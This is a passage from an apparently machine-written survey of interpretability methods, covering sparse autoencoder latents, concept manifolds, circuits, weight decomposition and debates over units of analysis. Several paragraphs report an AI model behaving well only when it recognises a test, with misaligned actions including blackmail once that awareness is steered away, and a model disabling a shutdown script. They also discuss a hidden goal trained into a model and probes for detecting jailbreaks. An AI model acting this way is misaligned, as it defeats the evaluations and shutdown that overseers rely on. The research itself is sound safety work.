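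Days of the week give at least seven natural places to cut the circle, while time of day gives none. If times are spread evenly around a circle, rotating all four latents by 45 degrees leaves the average error and average penalty unchanged, so the random initialization determines where the latents point. Two training runs can therefore produce different but equally valid sets of latents for the same circle.

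In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) develop this into a general account. In the best case, which they call "capture", a small group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape, and the same latents are active everywhere on the shape. In "shattering", separate latents cover separate regions of the shape. In "dilution", many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

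They first trained SAEs on artificial data made by adding together known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four latents at a time, and moved into dilution as that number rose. They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions it occupied, as happens in dilution. In most of the SAEs, some latents were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

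If this account is right, it explains some of the trouble researchers have had with SAEs. Changing one latent pushes an activation off the curve instead of along it, so steering with single latents is often unreliable. Latents also change between training runs, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable ones still span reproducible lower-dimensional subspaces. The account is less convincing as a general defence of SAEs, because it applies only to concepts that have such a shape. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope.

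### Products of roles and fillers

Word order poses a different problem for single directions. If a network only added a direction for "house" to a direction for "boat", it couldn't tell "house boat" from "boat house". In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue that networks solve this by multiplying a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role).

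Let "house" be (1, 2) and "boat" be (3, 1), and let the first position be (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). The tensor product of two vectors, written $\otimes$, is a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. For "house boat", the network adds two such tables:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

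"Boat house" gives a different table, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), whereas simply adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for either order. The words can also be recovered from the table. Multiplying the table for "house boat" by the first position's vector and halving the result gives (1, 2), the vector for "house".

McCoy and colleagues claim that a network's activations have the form this multiplication would produce, not that the network carries it out. That form is $W\big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\big) + b$, where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the fillers and roles, and $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the table into an ordinary activation vector. To test this claim, they fitted the formula to activations from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Then, in every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the task's input with the formula's output. With roles suited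 to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

The stronger causal evidence comes from editing one product at a time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting the product for "polite" describing the object and adding the one for "polite" describing the subject made GPT-OSS respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Another edit changed the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of that kind worked 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

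These results could also arise if the model had an unrelated direction for every pair, such as "polite, describing the subject". McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula without some of the pairs, then tested it on those pairs. If the directions were unrelated, the formula would do no better than guessing where the missing words went. It did substantially better than guessing on all the GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic, five of the six. The arithmetic edits therefore show that the model uses representations of numbers in particular positions, but they are weaker evidence that it builds those representations as products.

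The products fit the subspace view because, for any one role, the products with all possible fillers span a subspace. The formula also implies that the same fillers appear in a related arrangement in each role's subspace.

### Limits on size and shape

The whole activation space is also a subspace. Swapping the whole activation carries over the day of the week along with everything else the layer stores, so a successful swap shows little about how the layer represents days. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Researchers then have to justify their choice of subspace, which is much easier when it is small. Engels and colleagues used two dimensions for days, and Gurnee and colleagues compared their ablations with ablations of random subspaces of the same size. But results from even a small subspace can be misleading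 if changing it affects the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

A further danger with curved shapes is that a flexible enough definition of "shape" can fit anything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that unrestricted nonlinear maps can align any network perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a powerful enough map can compute the value the algorithm would have stored, even if the network doesn't compute it. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task about Mary and John using language models with random weights.

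Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider even linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly strict. It also reports that no pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, and it counts the circles of Engels and colleagues as linear features with several dimensions. The objection by Sutter and colleagues is weaker for those circles, since a linear probe can read both coordinates.

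McCoy and colleagues also limit what their formula can fit. They tested it on small networks that rearranged lists of letters. Labelling each letter by its neighbours gave 729 possible roles, while labelling it by its distance from both ends gave 21. The 21 roles fitted better, so the better fit didn't come from having more adjustable numbers. But the researchers still have to propose the roles, and a good fit doesn't show that the network uses every distinction between them.

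None of this shows that the shape matters in addition to the subspace, since a plane that contains a circle also contains many other curves. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape matters by comparing two routes between the same points. On the ideal day circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from all seven days. A route along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

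In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the fitted curve moved the model's answers through the days in order, while steering along the straight line made them jump between days that aren't neighbours. Steering along the line also moved the output probabilities further from those the model normally produces. For days, the score for this deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across days, months, letters and ages, the deviation was about 2.8 times as large along the line on average.

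They then ran the test in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path for days matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The path for ages matched less well, with 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. The search stayed within the dimensions the team had already used to fit the curve, so it couldn't have found a route outside them. Even so, the two routes in the first test share their endpoints, and knowing only the subspace would give no reason to prefer the curved one.

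Days and ages are convenient because researchers know the right order beforehand. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods for steering along curves need labelled averages and a choice between a loop and a sequence. Their own method needs neither, but they tested it on a similar set of four arithmetic tasks. Nobody knows what shape to expect for a concept such as deception. Bhalla and colleagues tried to find shapes without labels by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered known groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing. They call this a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

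## Circuits and weight components as the units of analysis

GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, as larger models do, but it can barely use the circle to add days. A list of the properties each model represents would not show that difference. Some researchers therefore want to explain models in terms of the parts that compute something, such as the weights that turn "Saturday" and "two days" into "Monday".

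Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that activations are only the results of a network's mechanisms, so a dictionary of activations doesn't describe the mechanisms themselves. They imagine a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder trained to imitate the layer can keep lowering its loss by adding increasingly specialised latents, so its description of the layer can keep growing even though the layer performs one simple operation.

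Circuits and weight components are two candidates for the parts of a network that compute. Researchers get weight components by splitting up the network's weights. Researchers were looking for parts that compute before either unit was proposed. Barez and colleagues compare today's circuits to work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states, from recurrent networks.

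### Scoring the edges of a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers first describe the network as a graph, whose nodes might be attention heads and MLP layers. An edge from one node to a later one represents the part of the later node's input that came from the earlier node. Researchers can change that part alone by path patching. They also choose the prompt pairs and the output measure, as in any patching experiment.

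Next they score every edge. The exact score is the indirect effect defined earlier, applied to an edge: the change in the output when only that edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Scoring 10,000 edges exactly on 500 prompts would take 10 million runs. Edge attribution patching, one of several shortcuts that Méloux and colleagues compare, estimates the score as

$$S(e) \approx (m' - m)\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial m},$$

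where $m$ and $m'$ are the values the edge carries on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $Y$ is the output measure. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the graph.

The shortcut can badly underestimate the effect of an important edge. Suppose an edge carries $m$ into a neuron that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 1)$, and that this output is the measure. If $m$ is 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, the true effect is 2. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero and the researcher would drop the edge. A more careful version averages the gradient at several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the interval and 1 for the rest, so the average is about 0.67 and the estimate is 2. Braun and colleagues point out that attention causes a similar problem,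 because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token hardly responds to small changes.

The researchers then average each edge's score over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges, up to a chosen number. They may also require these edges to connect the input to the output. To test the circuit, they run the network with all the edges outside it corrupted. Méloux and colleagues count how often the circuit's answer differs from the full model's and compare the two sets of output probabilities. Every step involves choices, and different prompts or settings can produce different circuits.

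If a circuit passes this test, its edges can reproduce the behaviour when all other edges carry corrupted values. Those other edges may still contribute to the behaviour in an ordinary run.

### Heads and latents as nodes

The nodes of the indirect-object circuit are attention heads. Heads are convenient because the architecture fixes them, there are few of them, and patching one involves no reconstruction error. But an edge between two heads shows only that one affects the other, so Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to work out what information passed between heads. A graph of heads also doesn't show whether a head does several jobs or shares one job with other heads.

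Marks and colleagues replaced the heads with SAE latents, an approach known as sparse feature circuits. These nodes are much finer, and each has a proposed meaning, so an edge might run from a latent for plural nouns to one for plural verbs. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from a team at OpenAI, reports that these circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues suggest this is because SAE training rewards latents that are rarely active, but does not reward having few connections between one layer's latents and the next.

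Better scoring may remove part of this problem. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues shrank when they improved their scoring, so some of the size of earlier circuits probably came from poor estimates. Attention is a second weakness of graphs of latents. The OpenAI team notes that Anthropic's attribution graphs do not fully explain why a head attends where it does. Later work made progress by scoring pairs of queries and keys, but many heads often share each connection in the results.

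### Splitting the weights

Braun and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long vector, $\theta^*$, and look for components $P_c$ that add up to it:

$$\theta^* = \sum_c P_c.$$

Each component assigns a value to every weight in the network, so it can span several heads or layers. Any network has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so Braun and colleagues also require that as few components as possible matter for any one input, and that each component be as simple as possible. They argue that components meeting these conditions should be called "mechanisms".

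Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}} = D\big(f(x;\theta^*),\, f(x;\kappa(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

The first is the mean squared error between the sum of the components and the original weights. In the second, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the $k$ components with the highest gradient scores on input $x$, and $D$ measures how much the output differs from the original when only those components are used. In the third, the $\lambda$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$, which measure how strongly the component acts along each of its independent directions. When $p$ is below 1, the penalty favours components that use few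 directions.

The pentagon network from the section on superposition shows what the method should find. Its weight matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. $W$ is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps a different column of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere. When only feature 1 is present, the matrix that keeps the first column gives almost the same output on its own as $W$ does. A standard matrix factorisation could return at most two parts, because $W$ has only two rows. APD returned five components that pointed almost exactly along the five columns, although they were about 11% too short.

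APD also did well on a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. It found a component for each function, even though each function used many neurons and each neuron served many functions. When Braun and colleagues spread the neurons over two layers, APD still found the functions, but more of its components mixed two functions. The method was impractical for larger networks. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, the researcher had to choose $k$ in advance, and small changes in the settings could spoil the result.

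Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with "subcomponents", each confined to one weight matrix. Each subcomponent has the form $uv^\top$, so it reads the activation along direction $v$ and writes along direction $u$. Small trained networks predict each subcomponent's importance $g$ on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1, and the output should not change. This leaves an important subcomponent intact, while an unimportant one may be scaled down by any amount or removed.

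Removing the unimportant parts at random is a stricter test than removing them all together. Suppose one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unimportant, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5. Random removal will eventually remove one without the other and reveal this effect.

The new method, SPD, recovered the pentagon's columns at almost their full length. It also solved a version of the pentagon network with an extra matrix in the middle, where APD had failed, and a three-layer version of the many-functions network.

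In the network with 50 neurons, however, the two methods decomposed the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the residual stream differently. APD split it into about 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD treated it as a single block that is always in use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD's result is right and APD's resulted from a badly chosen $k$, which is plausible, since the SPD components matched the original computation more closely. But they admit they had not known which answer to expect. This should worry supporters of the approach, because if the right decomposition was unclear in a toy model of this size, it will be much harder to recognise in a language model.

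### A decomposed language model

The largest network anyone has fully decomposed this way is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split its 24 weight matrices with a third method, VPD, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD uses random removals and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

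| Requirement | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to the weights | Penalty on the squared error | Penalty on the squared error | A leftover part makes the sum exact; a penalty keeps it small |
| Few parts matter on each input | Only the top $k$ parts are active | Penalty on predicted importance | Penalty on predicted importance |
| The output survives without the rest | Remove all the rest at once | Random removal, in all layers together and in one at a time | Random removal and worst-case removal |
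| Each part is simple | Penalty on singular values | One direction read, one written | As in SPD, with a penalty on parts that matter often |

The result had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each token position. Many were easy to interpret. For example, one in the second attention layer responded to forms of "to be" and mattered mainly after words such as "it" and "there".

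The decomposition also found structure that a graph of heads can miss. One head in that layer puts most of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". Other heads in the layer do the same to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both spread over several heads, together produce much of this behaviour. Of the query subcomponents they tested, only this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when removed.

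VPD also avoided the endless growth seen in the matrix layer example. When the team allowed it between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 every time. The transcoders trained for comparison used nearly all their latents.

Bushnaq and colleagues' most important experiment for circuit research uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They first searched for a set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction when they removed everything else, and found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two detect the verb and favour a pronoun. This account is easy to follow, and the same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". When they required the prediction to survive random and worst-case removal as well, they were left with 150 subcomponents.

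| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed in the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because removing everything else also removes the parts that favour other words. They are enough to produce "her", but they don't explain the model's probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, since researchers usually test them by removing everything else in one fixed way. The criticism seems fair, though they did not manage to explain the graph of 150 themselves.

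Their own decomposition also fails the test if the search is long enough. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. The divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination to 40 after 320 steps. They reply that perfect robustness is too much to ask, because a strong enough search can exploit noise in parts that play almost no role. But they can't say how much robustness is enough.

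The subcomponents also leave out some of what the model does. With all of them in place, the model's loss is 2.72, close to the original 2.71. With only those predicted to matter on each input, the loss is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. In earlier work, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a very large SAE degraded the model by a similar amount. This result is therefore respectable for a whole model, though the models are so different that even a rough comparison may not mean much.

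If weight components are the working parts of a model, people should be able to edit the model by changing them. The team picked a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with less effect on other text, and the team had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for them.

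Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the idea to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger, but decomposed only one of its weight matrices. They argue that the weights alone can't determine the right decomposition, so they tie each component to a feature in the activations and train the components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, a language model judge was shown four examples of a component's activity and one intruder. It picked out the intruder 62% of the time for their components and 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for VPD's.

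That is a large improvement in the components' readability. However, Cao and colleagues dropped both the requirement that components add up to the original weights and the test of removing components in combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on both to keep a decomposition from including parts that the network doesn't have. Without them, the method is closer to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues describe as a special case of their approach, and it may share the transcoder's problems.

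### Training networks with few weights

OpenAI's team tried to avoid the problem by training weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero, so that the networks would be easier to decompose. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

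They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find a circuit, they trained an on-off switch for each node, rather than scoring edges one by one. The switches were trained to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible, and each removed node was frozen at its average activation. The nodes are single neurons, single channels inside a head, and single coordinates that a component reads or writes, all much smaller than a head. At the same error on the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

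One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron is active on both kinds of mark, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have only 41 edges even when those outside the circuit are counted, so the team is optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

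A circuit for closing lists led to a more convincing test. The model has to close each list with one bracket or two, and it selects the number by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose it writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. After 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model should wrongly write one. The real model does fail on long nested lists. It can also be made to write two brackets after a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused the first mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests, but does not prove, that those models average too.

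*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses single weights as the unit of analysis. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

The OpenAI team estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to compete with the best ordinary ones. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day. Even among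 these, the list-closing circuit was harder to isolate, since its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

The main objection is that the models people use are not sparse, so we may learn little about them from a clear account of a sparse model. To address this, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They trained the sparse model to keep giving the right output when some of its layers were swapped for the ordinary model's. They then changed the sparse model's quote signal from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

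This shows that the two models' activations correspond well enough for a meaningful change to transfer from one to the other. It is much weaker evidence that the ordinary model computes the answer by the same steps, because many different circuits could respond to the same signal. The experiments also used a four-layer model and two very simple tasks. The team suggests training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as refusal or deception, without having to imitate a whole frontier model. Those behaviours will probably need far larger circuits than predicting a closing quotation mark does, and the team concedes that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

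## The view that no unit of analysis is privileged

Good experiments support using neurons, latents, subspaces, circuits and weight components as units of analysis, and none of these has made the others unnecessary. Some researchers conclude that the field should stop looking for the one right unit. Pragmatists would use whatever works on a task that matters. Pluralists expect different questions to need different units. Others would choose a unit separately for each behaviour and treat every choice as a hypothesis to test. All three positions require only that nobody has yet shown what a network's natural parts are, and they allow that such parts may exist.

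### The pragmatic turn

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a goal, such as being able to test whether future models are safe, and picks a proxy task that stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated ones only if those fail.

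Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

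Sometimes the easiest method involves no internal unit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda's team read its reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

### Detecting harmful intent

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how well they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. SAEs improved on this measure, but nobody knew how a given amount of error affected what an SAE could do. So in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team tried SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do well because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less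 likely to learn accidental patterns.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

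The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on similar prompts but noticeably worse on the new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

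The SAE caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

Smith and colleagues leave open whether harmful intent has a natural unit. The SAE may have missed one that exists, or "harmful intent" may be a loose human category that the model doesn't represent as one thing. In the second case, it would be surprising that a linear probe works so well. They found the result disheartening but not decisive, and cut back their SAE research only because other groups were getting similar results.

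### Latents against ordinary probes

The broadest of those results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary methods, using 113 datasets with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on separate test data.

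In this comparison, as in practice, adding an option can lower the test score. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.87 on the test. Someone who chooses by validation score will pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement on average when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare or mislabelled up to half the examples. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight latents,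 one of which was for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's AUROC on the new prompts by 0.024.

Results from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new design that beat older SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks but did only marginally better on the 113 datasets. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when probes could use five latents.

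The choice of baseline explains some of the results more favourable to SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a positive study by Gallifant and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with probes that used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe use all the tokens, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank.

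### Steering a named concept

Detection requires only a correlation, so SAEs might still be better at changing behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both uses on two Gemma 2 models. Its 500 concepts for each of four layers came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents, so every concept supposedly had its own latent. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept.

For steering, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

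| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| A direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

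These results are bad for SAEs, but they also count against the idea that each concept has a single right direction. A linear probe was the worst of these methods for steering but nearly the best for detection. Using the training examples to choose a latent greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues warned that the published labels were partly to blame, because they tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reversed the result. They labelled latents using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several sites the latents did about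 as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting.

Some latents steer well when their labels are right. This is less useful to someone who has to steer a particular concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen could drop the concepts that had no good latent. Prompting also did better on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that theirs were easier. More surprisingly, leaving out a filter for each latent's effect on the output made little difference. Latents chosen almost entirely by correlation mostly had the causal effects expected from their labels.

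### Finding unknown concepts

All these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named. Google DeepMind argues that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for. Once they know, they can collect examples of it and train a probe or compute a steering vector, which will usually work better. They can't collect examples of a concept that hasn't occurred to them, but an SAE gives them a list of candidates to look through.

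For example, researchers using SAEs to study made-up answers found some latents that were active on names the model could correctly answer questions about, and others that were active on unfamiliar names. Steering with these latents made the model invent facts about unfamiliar people or answer easy questions with "I don't know". SAEs also revealed a flaw in the harmful-intent project's data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before training their probes, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's near-perfect score, even though that probe outperformed it.

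A unit has to meet fewer requirements to be useful for discovery than for most other uses. A latent that is incomplete, or that disappears when someone retrains the SAE, can still suggest an idea that researchers then test by other means. For example, ten latents led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve for counting characters, which they then tested by other means.

But researchers have made fewer comparisons with simple methods here, and the results are less favorable to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, SAEs helped teams find a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Google DeepMind calls this great work but notes that the teams had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an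 elaborate text search.

### Different units for different questions

A pluralist would expect AxBench's results for linear probes, since reading a concept and changing it are different tasks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller and colleagues (2026), classifies interpretability research by the kind of mediator it uses and argues more generally that the best choice depends on the aims of the study. A mediator is whatever carries the effect of a cause to an outcome, as the attention head does in the formula for indirect effects. The survey also calls for standard tests that compare different kinds of mediator, and for new mediators that are easier to understand without requiring too much computation.

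Units that let researchers read a property from a model don't always let them change that property alone. Suppose a model stores two properties as the numbers $a$ and $b$, and a dictionary returns $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$. A linear classifier can recover $a$ exactly, as $(u+v)/2$. But raising $u$ by 1 while holding $v$ fixed raises both $a$ and $b$ by 0.5.

Joshi and colleagues propose more generally that the precision with which units must be identified depends on the task. Classification still works under any invertible linear mixing of the coordinates. Steering may need only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates. They leave open how much precision each task needs in practice. If the proposal is right, pluralism about units could let researchers predict which units will fail at which tasks.

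Without predictions like these, pluralists can defend any unit, because a unit that fails on one question may always suit another. Hu and colleagues partly guard against this by asking researchers to state exactly what they are explaining before they choose a unit, and then to test that unit against its neighbours. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the wider population still carries out the computation without it, and one who finds a structure across many neurons should check whether a few would be enough.

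They give an example from neuroscience. Neurons on both sides of a mouse's motor cortex are active before a planned movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side in a 2016 study, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Someone who had experimented on only one side might have concluded that each side maintains the plan by itself. The two results support a different unit, a pair of partly redundant modules that can restore each other.

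Hu and colleagues expect that some tests will favour the original unit, some will favour a more abstract one, and some will show that several levels each capture part of the mechanism. Their position seems the most reasonable of the three, because it lets evidence count against a unit. But they report no experiments of their own and give no rule for choosing between a simple unit and a complicated one that predicts slightly better.

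### When success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues object that pragmatism assumes what it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. To know that it will, researchers have to rule out other internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. They accept that a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical uses.

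The Sonnet 4.5 result shows the difficulty, because two explanations predict the same rise. The steering vector may have stopped the model from recognising tests and so revealed how it would behave in real use, or it may also have contained something related to misbehaviour and caused the 8% itself. Lindsey's team also found vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike this one, did not lead it to blackmail anyone. All these vectors would have scored equally well on a proxy that measured only what the model wrote about being tested.

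Applying the vector where nothing suggests a test could separate the explanations. If the vector only removes suspicion, it should hardly change behaviour there.

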